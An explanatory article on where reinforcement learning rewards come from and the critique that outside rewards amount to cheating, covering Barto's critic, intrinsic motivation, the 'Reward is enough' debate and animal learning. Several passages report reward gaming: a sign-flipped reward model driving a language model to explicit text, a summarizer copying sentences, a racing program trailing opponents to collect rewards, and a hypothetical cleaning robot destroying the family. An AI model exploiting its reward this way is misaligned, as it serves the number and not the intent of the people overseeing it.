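# Outside and self-generated rewards in learning systems, and the charge that reinforcement learning cheats

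## What is a reward signal, and who supplies it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the system receives a single number, the reward signal, and the learning algorithm adjusts its behavior to increase the total reward over time. The name comes from animal psychology, where reinforcement means an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the "Law of Effect," under which a satisfying outcome strengthens the tendency to repeat the action that came before it. The simplest reinforcement learning algorithms follow this law. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play backgammon and Go at the level of the best human players, to steer drones, and to shape the answers of chatbots.

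The reward is a number that the learning algorithm takes as given. Some critics see this as a kind of cheating, because whoever supplies the number may already have done some of the work that requires intelligence, or may have substituted their own goals for the system's. Other researchers have tried to build systems that produce their own rewards. Both groups describe rewards as coming from "outside" or "inside", but those words have more than one meaning.

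### The loop

The learner and its surroundings take turns. The learner receives an observation, such as a camera image or the layout of a game board, and picks an action. One time step later, it receives a reward signal and a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

The reward signal scores what happened but doesn't give the right answer. Todd Gureckis, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, a draft textbook chapter, compares it to a grade. A parent who hears a child call a bird a dog can give the right answer by saying "no, that's a bird". A student who gets back only a grade knows how well the exam went but still has to work out what to write next time. Scores are often much easier to get than right answers. For example, anyone can count the toys left on the floor, even if nobody knows the best way to tidy the room.

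The learner's rule for picking actions is its *policy*. A policy can be a table with one action for each situation, or a large neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come. Most algorithms discount the later ones:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time t onward, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward signal that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, and distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones when γ is near 1. A discount below 1 also keeps the sum finite when there is no last step. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

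Since the return cannot be known in advance, most algorithms estimate it. The *value* of a situation is the expected return from there if the learner keeps to its current policy. Reward and value can easily differ. A chess program that gets 1 for a win and 0 for everything else receives no reward for a strong position in the middle of the game, but the position has a high value because wins tend to follow it.

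### A corridor with a reward at the end

For example, a learner in a corridor of three cells, with a door at the far end, can step forward, step back or stand still. Going through the door brings a reward of 1 and ends the run, every other step brings 0, and the discount is 0.9. The cell next to the door has a value of 1 because stepping forward brings the reward at once. Two steps from the door, the first step brings 0 and the second brings a discounted 1, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Three steps away, the value is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A learner that always takes the most valuable step walks straight to the door.

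It has to discover those numbers first. At the start every value is 0, and the learner wanders about until it happens to go through the door. After each step it updates the value of the cell it has just left:

new V(s) = V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s is the cell it left, s′ is the cell it entered, and α is a step size, say 0.5. The bracket holds the prediction error, the gap between the return the learner expected and the return it now has reason to expect. Suppose the learner walks the corridor from end to end several times. On the first walk only the cell by the door changes, from 0 to 0.5. On the second, the middle cell rises to 0.225, because it led to a cell that already had some value, and the cell by the door rises to 0.75. The farthest cell first moves on the third walk, to about 0.1. After many walks the three settle at 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

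In this procedure, only the reward of 1 makes the door good. If the reward were −1, walking forward from the same three cells would be worth −1, −0.9 and −0.81, while standing still would be worth 0. The same algorithm would then learn to stay away from the door.

Smaller changes can also remove the learner's reason to leave promptly. If 1 is added to every reward, an ordinary step earns 1 and the door earns 2. The door is still the larger reward, but staying forever earns a discounted total of 10, compared with 2 for leaving at once from the nearest cell. If the rewards are left as they were and the discount is set to 1, all three cells are worth 1, and a learner that waits an hour before leaving does as well as one that leaves immediately.

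A sign flip of this kind has happened by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers trained a language model to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone, using a reward that represented human approval. A bug reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a second term, which ties the model's output to ordinary language, so the text stayed readable. The human raters had been told to rate sexually explicit passages very low, so the model quickly learned to write only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

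### Who writes the number

The theory of reinforcement learning doesn't specify where rewards come from. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Barto (2012) points out that the mathematics requires only a reward function, a rule that turns situations (or situations and actions) into bounded numbers. Barto, one of the founders of the field, considers this a strength because it lets the same algorithms serve very different problems, though somebody still has to write the rule.

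In a video game, the programmers supplied the reward when they wrote the scoring rules, long before any learner played. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used the scores of seven Atari games as rewards, but the researchers changed them for training. Because scores run on very different scales from game to game, they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, which made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that this clipping leaves the learner unable to distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still trains on clipped Atari rewards but reports its results in raw game score, so the learner is evaluated on a slightly different measure from the one it is trained to maximize.

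Some researchers replace the score. The Atari game Skiing combines the player's time and the penalties for missed gates into one score, which the learner receives only at the end of a run, making the game hard to learn. *HackAtari* (2024), a toolkit for modifying Atari games, lets researchers write their own reward function instead. Its example starts with a reward for skiing downhill and brings in the poles later.

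A robot has no score, so its engineers have to invent one. Gureckis suggests rewarding a tidying robot for the number of objects it has put away. In a common classroom example, a robot that collects empty cans in an office gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The size of the penalty reflects a judgment about how many cans offset one rescue. With a much smaller penalty, the robot might get the most reward by searching until its battery runs out. Such rules are short but easy to get wrong. Gureckis's draft also proposes keeping a robot charged with a reward "inversely proportional to the battery reading", which, taken literally, gives the largest reward when the battery is nearly empty.

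Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good chatbot answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) summarizes one widely used method, which first fits a *reward model* to human preferences. The reward model is a network that takes in text and outputs a number. The method then trains the language model to maximize that number without drifting too far from its original version.

Several parties shaped the reward in the cheerful-continuation experiment. The researchers wrote the instructions, freelancers working through the company Scale AI picked the best of four continuations, and the reward model generalized from their choices. Across the project's tasks, the reward model learned from at most 60,000 human choices, while the language model made 2 million attempts, so humans never read most of the texts that earned a reward. The humans also often disagreed. On the cheerfulness task, two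 freelancers picked the same continuation 38 percent of the time and two of the researchers 62 percent, where chance would give 25. In a related task, the researchers wanted good summaries of news articles, but the freelancers favored summaries that copied from the article, and the trained model copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time.

In the same project, a much cruder reward came from a few lines of code, which gave a fixed −1 to any continuation that lacked a period in roughly the right place, with no human or reward model involved. Automatic answer checking works on the same principle. A program compares the model's solution to a math problem with a stored one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this a *verifiable reward*. The check is mechanical, but someone still had to choose the problems and supply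 the answers or tests.

### Rewards, reward signals and predictors of reward

In everyday speech, and roughly in psychology too, a reward is an object or event, such as a cookie. Barto quotes the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who describes rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more" and distinguishes them from reward signals, which reward neurons in the brain produce. The number in reinforcement learning corresponds to the neural signal, not to the object. The object and the signal can occur separately. Water that is rewarding to a thirsty animal may produce little signal in one that has just drunk its fill. A memory can trigger a reward signal with no object present, and animals with no unmet needs will work hard for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain.

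A *primary reward* is one that evolution or a designer built in from the start, such as food or escape from danger for an animal, or the 1 at the door for the learner in the corridor. A *secondary reward* is something that has become rewarding because the learner found that it predicts primary reward. In the corridor, the cell by the door becomes a secondary reward. Its value is 0.5 after the first walk. On the second walk, stepping into it brings a primary reward of 0, but the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Many algorithms respond to such a rise in expected return as they would to a reward, by strengthening the action that led to it. Barto's example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s. An early move that prepared a much later advance could earn credit at once, because it raised the program's estimate of its chances.

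Secondary rewards depend on the primary reward behind them. If we remove the 1 at the door, the values in the corridor fall back toward 0 over later walks. In animals, too, a secondary reward loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it often enough. So even in an ordinary video game, a learner makes many of the rewards it learns from, but it derives them all from a primary reward that something else supplies.

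### Two boundaries

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has one box for the "agent" and another for the "environment", with the reward arriving from the environment. The agent box stands only for the component that learns from reward, the *learner*, and Barto warns against reading it as a whole animal or robot. The learner's environment includes the rest of the body. By convention, whatever the learner cannot change at will lies outside it, including a robot's motors and battery gauge. The code that computes the reward is also outside, because a learner that could set its reward to any number would have no task left.

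Barto then draws a second, larger boundary around the whole system, which he labels the "organism". This boundary divides the learner's environment into an external part, which includes the room, the food and other people, and an internal part, which includes hormone levels and memories. The mechanism that computes the reward signal, which Barto calls the critic, is in the internal part, so it is outside the learner but inside the organism.

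Suppose the can-collecting robot carries a circuit that rewards its learner for recharging. That reward crosses only the inner boundary, whereas an Atari score crosses both. For software, the outer boundary is partly a matter of choice, because a program has no physical surface. Companies normally release a chatbot without its reward model, which is a reason to count the reward model as outside.

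A reward can come "from outside" in two senses. It can come from outside the learner, as every reward in reinforcement learning does by definition. It can also come from outside the whole system, as a game score or a human rating does, but the satisfaction of drinking when thirsty does not. The word "agent" is used for both the learner and the whole system. Barto's diagrams use it for the learner and place the critic outside it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis use it for the whole creature and write that all reward signals arise inside it, which is compatible with the diagrams. Barto's reply to the charge that rewards in reinforcement learning must be external depends on this distinction.

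Psychologists also distinguish *extrinsic motivation*, acting for a prize, a grade or a wage, from *intrinsic motivation*, doing something for its own sake, as in play and exploration. This distinction matches neither boundary. Curiosity usually needs something in the world to be curious about, and the pleasure of a meal depends on the state of the stomach as well as on the food. Intrinsic reward isn't simply secondary reward either, because children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to anything else they want.

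Barto and colleagues conclude that evolution built in rewards for exploration and play just as it did for eating. They see a continuum between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. Eating serves survival and reproduction directly, while play serves them indirectly and less certainly. By analogy, a robot's reward for recharging falls near the extrinsic end, and a reward for getting better at predicting what its camera will show next would fall near the intrinsic end, even though the robot could compute both on the same onboard chip.

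## Why is learning from outside rewards called cheating?

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of DeepMind published "Reward is enough". They proposed that a learner that maximizes reward in a rich enough environment will develop most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. Several replies to the paper expressed an older suspicion that a system trained on outside rewards gets credit for work that someone else did.

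In one reply, *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Samuel Alexander uses the word "cheat" for a narrower case. He asks whether rewards could lead a learner to design other learners. A researcher could make this look easy by taking the code of an existing learner and rewarding the system only for typing it out character by character. Alexander rejects this setup because copying fixed code takes none of the ingenuity needed to design a learner. Most outside rewards reveal much less of the solution. An Atari score shows how well the learner is doing, but the programmer who wrote the scoring rules may be a poor player.

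The general complaint has four versions, and a person can accept any one and reject the rest. Some critics argue that the outside world contains no rewards. Others argue that writing a reward function already solves much of the problem, that a system with outside rewards has no goals of its own, or that a lot of learning happens without any reward.

### A world without scores

When a cup falls off a table, the world changes, but no number comes with the change. If an animal learns from a number, something in the animal must have computed it from what the animal saw and felt. A theory in which the environment sends the reward therefore treats part of the animal's mind as part of its surroundings. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg and the neuroscientist Hadi Vafaii have both made similar arguments.

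*Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a blog post that builds on their arguments, compares reward with color. Photons exist outside the head, but the brain constructs color from the electrical signals that reach it. The post claims the brain must infer reward in the same way. It disputes a passage in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that treats the computation of reward as "external to the agent".

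Much of this dispute comes from the two meanings of "agent". In Barto's diagram and the one in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh et al., 2010), all reward comes from an internal environment, a view its defenders also support with brain anatomy and evolution. So a reinforcement learning researcher can agree with Goldberg and Vafaii about animals without changing any equations. The blog post's claim that a fully self-generated reward breaks a basic assumption of the field goes too far, because such a reward still comes from outside the learner, which is all the mathematics needs.

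The objection applies more strongly to researchers' usual practice of using rewards such as game scores, which come from outside the whole system. Kory Mathewson's *The Reward Problem* (2024), a workshop paper from Google DeepMind, gives a practical reason for this practice. If the reward belongs to the environment, researchers can compare several learners on the same score, which they can't do if each learner computes its own reward. But someone has to write a reward function for every new environment, and nobody has written one for the real world.

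Moving the reward inside the system also leaves open whether a single number can represent everything the system cares about. Vafaii organizes an online series of debates about reinforcement learning, and in March 2026 it hosted David Abel of Google DeepMind. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan had questioned the "reward hypothesis", Sutton's claim that any goal can be described as maximizing the expected sum of one reward signal. According to Hadi Vafaii (2026), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, Abel presented a theorem that settles when the claim is true. A reward function and a discount can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

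- They rank every pair of outcomes, allowing ties.
- They never run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.
- Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't change which gamble ranks higher.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it still outweighs everything else.
- Discounting stays consistent over time.

If any condition fails, no reward function of this kind captures the preferences. People seem to violate several of them; someone who avoids risk for its own sake, for example, violates the third. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik cited the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of the painter Gauguin, who has to weigh his duty to his family against his art. The two may have no common scale. The neuroscientist Michael DeWeese defended reward by arguing that brains do have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for valuing both a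 walk on the beach and an apple. He suggested that apparent violations might come from the shortcuts a limited brain has to take.

The theorem takes the preferences as given. When another participant asked how the theorem relates to the origin of rewards, Abel answered that the origin of preferences is a separate question. Goldberg and Vafaii's complaint is therefore best read as a request for a missing theory. Reinforcement learning covers in detail what a learner does with a reward signal, but covers little of how an animal comes to have the mechanism that computes it.

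### Design work inside the reward

The next version of the charge is about who deserves credit for the learner's success. A learner can succeed only if its reward and other built-in parts make success possible, and the people who design those parts need to understand the task to design them well. On this view, some of the intelligence in the finished system belongs to the designers.

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat makes this argument about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its creators wrote that it learned "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Roitblat points out that its network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move, so AlphaZero never had to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it couldn't pile up the stones. The designers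 also supplied the rules and a method for searching the tree of possible moves. Roitblat credits AlphaZero's success largely to the people who reduced board games to a search problem.

Roitblat thinks psychologists have made the same mistake before. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a neural network that learned the past tenses of English verbs, apparently with a general learning mechanism. Two years later Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever showed that Rumelhart and McClelland's encoding of word sounds already contained the information the network needed. In the behaviorist B. F. Skinner's experiments, reward similarly appeared to create behavior that the animals were already inclined to produce. A rat in a bare box can do little except wander about and touch the lever, and pigeons will peck a lit key in a dark box even without a reward. Roitblat compares reward with natural selection,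 which can only choose among variants that already exist. For example, a mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar, even though those abilities would be useful there.

These examples show that learners need a lot of built-in help, but little of that help is in the reward. A Go program's reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move, and nobody could learn to play Go well by reading that reward function. Even this simple reward took some design work, as Mathewson notes, because human rule sets give different winners in rare cases, and the programmers had to adopt rules that a computer could score.

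Other rewards contain much more advice. Mathewson separates "the RL problem" of maximizing a given reward signal from "the reward problem" of turning what people want into a reward signal. For OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, people who knew the game well built the reward from many weighted signals in the game. OpenAI also trained a version that was rewarded only for winning and penalized only for losing, which learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while partway through. The detailed reward carried useful knowledge of the game, although the learner still improved without it.

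Sony's program for the racing game Gran Turismo started with a reward for progress around the track and penalties for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing grip. When an opponent was fast enough, the program learned to follow it and collect progress rewards without risking a crash. The researchers noticed this by watching the program drive, and they added a reward for overtaking. The program's improvement therefore came partly from what its designers had learned.

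Daniel Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, gives the example of a researcher who wants a humanoid robot to fetch coffee. If the only reward comes on delivery, the robot has no guidance until it first succeeds by accident, and it may spend a long time on irrelevant actions such as attempting handstands. The researcher can add small rewards for standing, walking and grasping the cup, and penalties for spilling coffee or bumping into people. Burfoot objects that the researcher has then given up most of the benefit of machine learning, which is that the computer finds the solution. If the researcher later wants the robot to mow lawns, much of the work is wasted.

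A short reward function avoids that work but can leave out something important. Silver and colleagues suggested that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to develop perception, memory, language and enough social intelligence to persuade children to make less mess. Vacslav Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could also maximize cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Someone has to add constraints to prevent this, and check them again whenever the household gets a new pet or child. Glukhov argues that the robot cannot learn a rule such as "don't kill" by trial and error, because it would have to break the rule to learn it.

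The amount of hidden work therefore depends on the task. It is small when checking a result is much easier than producing it, as in Go, and large when the designer has to reward each step or rule out a long list of disasters. An outside reward doesn't by itself show that the designer solved the problem.

Alexander asks whether a learner could take over the designers' job. In the environment he proposes, the learner has to write the code for another learner and prove that the code will always produce an action. It then receives a reward equal to the new learner's quality. The environment sets the number of keystrokes in advance, because otherwise the learner might produce many trivial designs for quick rewards. But the environment needs a measure of quality, and someone has to supply that too. The best-known candidate, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, combines a learner's performance across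 a very wide range of environments, but no program can compute it exactly. Alexander takes no position on whether computers will master this kind of design. Language models now routinely write code for learning algorithms, but they acquired much of that ability from programs people wrote.

### Other people's goals

According to the ownership version of the complaint, a goal belongs to a system only if it arises from the system's own condition. An outside reward comes from the wishes of a programmer or a rater, so on this view a system that pursues it is carrying out someone else's project, however skillfully it does so. The complaint applies even if the reward function took almost no effort to write.

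Claudius Gros (2009), in *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems*, calls the question of what to do at any given moment "the motivational problem". Every animal has to solve it, but a soccer-playing robot does not. The robot chooses its moves by computing where the ball is going and where the other players are, but it never chooses between soccer and some other activity. It plays until the match ends or the battery fails, with no anger or curiosity to interrupt it. Gros calls such a robot autonomous, since nobody steers it during the match, but not "self-active".

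Gros's alternative is a reward that comes from internal regulation. The brain uses chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin to adjust how readily whole regions respond and learn, and Gros links these adjustments to emotion. An angry person usually tries to become less angry and feels content on succeeding, which rewards whatever they did. In a machine, a regulating process would have a preferred level of activity, and the system would generate a reward signal when the process was active too often or too rarely. Gros presents this as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that there was no direct clinical evidence that it holds generally.

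The proposal also shows how hard it is to say what makes a goal one's own. In Gros's account, genes set an animal's preferred levels and an engineer would set a robot's, so neither chooses its own. Gros even describes a chess program as having one "survival variable", its chance of winning, where an animal has many, such as blood sugar and blood pressure. If so, the chess program differs from the animal in having a single drive with no others competing against it. That difference has little to do with whether the reward comes from inside or outside, since an engineer could give a robot several competing outside rewards or a single internal one.

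Enactive theorists, who hold that minds arise from the ways living things keep themselves alive, set a stricter standard. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argue that a goal belongs to a system only if the system's continued existence depends on what it does. A bacterium that fails to find food falls apart, but a robot with a flat battery is still a robot, so even an internal reward for recharging wouldn't give it a goal of its own. This standard avoids the problem of preset levels, but it rules out nearly every existing machine, whatever the source of its reward, so it is more an argument about life than about outside rewards. At Abel's session, Gopnik raised a separate difficulty, that enactivists have traditionally rejected internal representations, which Gopnik thought an agent-centered theory could keep.

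Florentin Wörgötter has made machines that learn from built-in reflexes instead of a reward, and the philosopher Aaron Sloman argues that a system can have motives that don't come from a reward.

Mathewson accepts that the goals come from other people and considers this desirable. Researchers want machines to act on human preferences, and human judgment will remain the test of whether a machine behaves well. But the people who write a reward function often don't have to live with the resulting behavior. For a machine built to serve others, this separation may matter more than whether its goals are its own.

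### Learning that no reward explains

The last version of the charge is that a system that learns only from reward must be missing something, because animals and people also learn things they aren't specifically rewarded for.

The classic evidence is an experiment that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions and counted wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found food only from day 11 onward. By day 12, these rats were making about as few errors as the rats that had found food every day. They had apparently learned the layout during the unrewarded days but had no reason to use it until food appeared.

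The simple algorithm from the corridor example would learn much more slowly, because it would spread value back from the food only one position per run. Some algorithms pass credit back along the whole path at once, but after a single run they would also credit the wrong turns made on that run. A rat that already had a map of the maze could work out a route to the food.

A defender can reply that the rats were rewarded during the first ten days, because exploring a new place may be rewarding in itself, and so may being lifted out of the maze at the end. The slight improvement of the rats that never found food fits this reply. But a reward for exploring explains why the rats walked around and doesn't explain how they could later find the shortest way to food. If anything, it would have encouraged them to keep visiting the dead ends.

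Curiosity is also hard to turn into a simple reward. If the rats were seeking surprise, their reward should have faded as the maze became familiar. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* notes that the night sky is among the most predictable things people see, yet it has held scientists' attention for thousands of years. The post concludes that human scientists seek explanations, which a reward for surprise doesn't capture.

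The argument from children's grammar goes back to Noam Chomsky's attack on Skinner. As Burfoot summarizes it, parents don't punish grammatical mistakes or reward correct speech, yet children learn very complicated rules. This is weaker evidence than the maze, because children benefit from speaking well in other ways, such as being understood. Still, a toddler who asks for a cookie ungrammatically and gets it receives the same reward as for asking correctly, so the reward gives little information about which rule to change. Language models have since shown that a system can learn grammar without any reward, by predicting the next word of a text, though this doesn't prove that children learn it the same way.

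Burfoot extends the argument to perception with a story about a rabbit called Pedro, who nearly dies after eating an unfamiliar leaf with a hooked shape, a wavy edge and lengthwise veins. Pedro has to recognize that leaf next time, because a second mistake might kill him, and he can do so only if he already notices shapes, edges and veins. But until that day, he would have earned exactly the same rewards if he had seen every leaf as a thin green blob, so reward could not have trained him to notice these details. Evolution could have built in some of this ability. Burfoot suggests that the brain learns the rest by trying to predict its own stream of sensory data. He notes that most of life passes on a "hedonic plateau" where the reward hardly changes, while the senses keep delivering huge amounts of information.

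In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Steven Byrnes argues that the brain should keep reward away from perception, because training perception on reward would lead to wishful thinking. He gives the example of a man who wakes up on a camping trip and sees a huge spider running toward him. If a single learning rule changed the man's whole brain to make such a bad experience less likely, he might sensibly become less keen on camping in the outback. But he might also become less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system might become less likely to classify a spider as a spider. Byrnes argues that low-level perception learns by prediction instead.

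Byrnes's best-known example is birdsong. Suppose you are designing the brain of a young bird, which contains a mechanism that judges how good its song sounds. If better singing is more rewarding, a bird that sings badly will find practice unrewarding and look for food instead, even though it most needs the practice. If practice is more rewarding the worse the song sounds, and the same signal also trains the singing, the bird will learn to sing badly. Rewarding improvement fails too, because a slow learner would give up. The solution is to send different reward signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward for a better song, and the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practicing when the song is poor. Byrnes cites neuroscience research from 2011 as evidence that this arrangement evolved.

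This example shows less than the essay's title suggests, since both parts of the bird's brain still learn from reward. It counts against a single reward signal for the whole system, whereas the spider and the poison leaf count against using reward for every kind of learning. Byrnes also criticizes Silver and colleagues for blurring two versions of the claim that reward is enough to produce intelligence. The first is about evolution, and it is obviously true if evolution counts as a reward-maximizing process, because humans exist. The second is about learning within one lifetime, and Byrnes thinks it is mostly false for animals. Even so, Byrnes expects advanced AI to have reinforcement learning at its core, alongside other kinds of learning.

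### The machinery around the reward

Silver and colleagues could answer that a system with several reward signals and a separate predictor is still doing reinforcement learning, with a more sophisticated algorithm. Richard Loosemore, in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, argues that this answer makes the term "reinforcement learning" meaningless. He wrote the essay to dismiss fears of a superintelligent machine driven by reward.

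Loosemore starts from a rat that presses a lever by chance, gets food and presses again. He says the behaviorist theory is interesting because the rat needs no understanding of what it is doing. The theory has more trouble with a student who solves an equation using L'Hôpital's rule, a technique from calculus. The student could have done many other things, such as singing or going home, and probably never solved that exact equation before. Similarly, someone who goes to college to get a good job hasn't tried it several times and found that it led to one. To handle such cases, behaviorists added parts to the theory, such as a memory of past actions that the animal could review. Loosemore argues that these additions ended up providing nearly all of the explanation. If only one parameter among thousands represents reward, he sees no point in naming the whole system after it, and he says that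 cognitive psychologists eventually stopped trying.

A reader replied to the essay that Loosemore had described an obsolete version of the method. A modern learner can predict the future reward from each action and choose the best one, and the theory doesn't restrict how it makes the prediction. It can use general knowledge about colleges without having attended one. This answers the claim that reinforcement learning cannot handle new or distant goals, but it also supports part of Loosemore's point, because the predictor now explains most of the student's success.

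But a small part of a system can have a large effect, as the sign error in the cheerful-text experiment showed. The model's knowledge of English came from elsewhere, but the reward determined how the model used it. One often has to look at the reward to explain what a system writes, even though its ability to write comes from its machinery.

Loosemore also predicted that the computing power needed for reinforcement learning would grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. He said a hobbyist's circuit board could learn to balance a stick, a PC could learn to fly a model helicopter, and Go or Atari would take tens of thousands of processor cores. An artificial rat that could get by in the real world would need more than all the computers on Earth. Learning to cook a meal would take the computing power of a local cluster of galaxies, and matching Winnie the Pooh would require turning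 every molecule in the universe into a computer.

Andrey Kurenkov was more cautious in *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (The Gradient, 2018). He doubted that learning from reward alone, with no prior knowledge or instruction, was the right approach to open-ended tasks such as driving a car or holding a conversation. He noted that OpenAI's Dota system had needed 128,000 processor cores, 256 graphics processors and thousands of years' worth of play. Dota is far more complex than Go, though, and even this hardware was closer to Loosemore's estimate for Go than to his estimate for a rat.

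Loosemore's prediction has failed if it is read as a forecast about systems that use reinforcement learning. AI companies now use this method to train large language models, with rewards based on human preferences or automatic checks. These models hold conversations, write complex software and prove new theorems, and they run in ordinary data centers. Their success is weaker evidence about learning from reward alone, because they learn to predict vast amounts of text before they receive any rewards. Loosemore could call the text prediction added machinery. It also resembles Kurenkov's 2018 recommendation to give the learner knowledge from elsewhere before it learns from reward.

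## Do animal brains also get their reward from outside the learner?

According to Barto, an animal's learner also gets its reward from outside itself, because the critic that computes the reward signal is a separate part of the same nervous system. This does not explain where the critic itself came from. Singh et al. attribute it to evolution, and they ran simulations to find out what kinds of reward an evolutionary search would select.

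### A boundary inside the body

Sutton and Barto treat anything a learner cannot change at will as outside the learner. This boundary depends on what the learner controls, not on what it knows. A learner may know exactly how the critic computes its reward and still find the reward hard to earn, just as someone can understand how a Rubik's cube turns without being able to solve it.

In an animal, the rule puts the muscles, skeleton and sense organs outside the learner. Hunger is outside too, since a hungry rat cannot decide to be full. Singh et al. relabel the learner's outputs as "decisions", because the muscles still have to turn them into movements. Some decisions act only within the body, such as Barto's example of secreting a hormone.

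Barto illustrates the influence of the body's state with a 1971 experiment in which S. O. Mollenauer trained rats to run down an alley to food. Rats that trained hungry ran faster than rats that trained well fed. A third group trained hungry, but Mollenauer tested them when they were full. They slowed down immediately, before they could have learned that the food was now less rewarding.

A learner with information only about the alley would have kept running fast until a few disappointing meals lowered its estimates. Giving the learner information about its hunger wouldn't fully account for the result either, because these rats had trained in the alley only when hungry. A simple table of values would hold no useful estimate for running the alley on a full stomach.

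Brain anatomy broadly fits Barto's picture. Ott (2019), in *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describes dopamine-producing neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a small region in the midbrain, that send signals to the nucleus accumbens and the cerebral cortex, where they help shape learning. So one part of the brain does send something like a teaching signal to other parts. But dopamine neurons seem to signal prediction errors, which correspond to the whole bracket in the corridor formula, not to the reward R inside it. Their activity already includes learned expectations, so finding these neurons does not identify the mechanism that computes primary reward.

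Ott nevertheless uses the anatomy to criticize reinforcement learning. A game-playing program can't change how much an event is worth to it, because the game sets the reward. Nothing in human anatomy makes it rewarding to see a ball cross a line, yet soccer fans feel euphoric when it does. Barto's version of the theory allows for this, because a robot's memories, beliefs and even its current policy can all feed into its reward function. Ott's complaint applies to how most researchers use the theory.

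Researchers also have some freedom in where they draw the boundary. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers programs that process their input before learning from it, for example by shrinking a camera image. One researcher may count this step as part of the environment and another as part of the learner. The program runs identically either way, but the two researchers can get different "optimal" values for the same problem. Whether a reward comes from outside the learner therefore depends partly on how someone describes the system, so an outside reward is a weak basis for a charge of cheating.

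### Evolution as a search for rewards

Animals act as if many things besides food and sex were rewarding. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new place. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. It may seem odd that animals evolved to find this rewarding, since evolutionary success depends on leaving descendants.

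To study this, Singh et al. define an *optimal reward function*. The procedure for finding one has five steps:

1. Fix a learner A, including its senses, its learning algorithm and the length of its life.
2. Choose a fitness function F, which gives a single score to a whole life history h. The score might be the number of offspring.
3. Choose a set of environments and the probability P of being born into each.
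4. Choose a space R of candidate reward functions. Let the learner live many lives with each candidate r, in environments drawn from P, and average the fitness scores.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest average.

In symbols, the best reward function is

r\* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩ and E ∼ P

Here "arg max" means the r that makes the following quantity largest, 𝔼 is the average, and ⟨A(r), E⟩ is learner A living in environment E with reward function r. The learner acts to increase r and never receives F, though evolution selects for results with high F.

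The space R must include a function that rewards fitness as it occurs, for example by giving 1 for each birth and 0 otherwise. The best reward function in R therefore can't do worse than this one. If some other function does better, evolution will favor rewards for things other than reproduction.

In this framework, evolution searches for a reward function that works across many lives and environments, and within each life the learner searches for behavior that suits its own environment. Singh et al. predicted that the reward function would capture what stays the same across environments and leave the rest to learning.

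### Boxes of food

Their first simulation uses a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, so there are six possible layouts. The learner can move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box always contains food, but after opening it the learner has only one time step to eat before the food escapes. The open box then has a 1 in 10 chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime.

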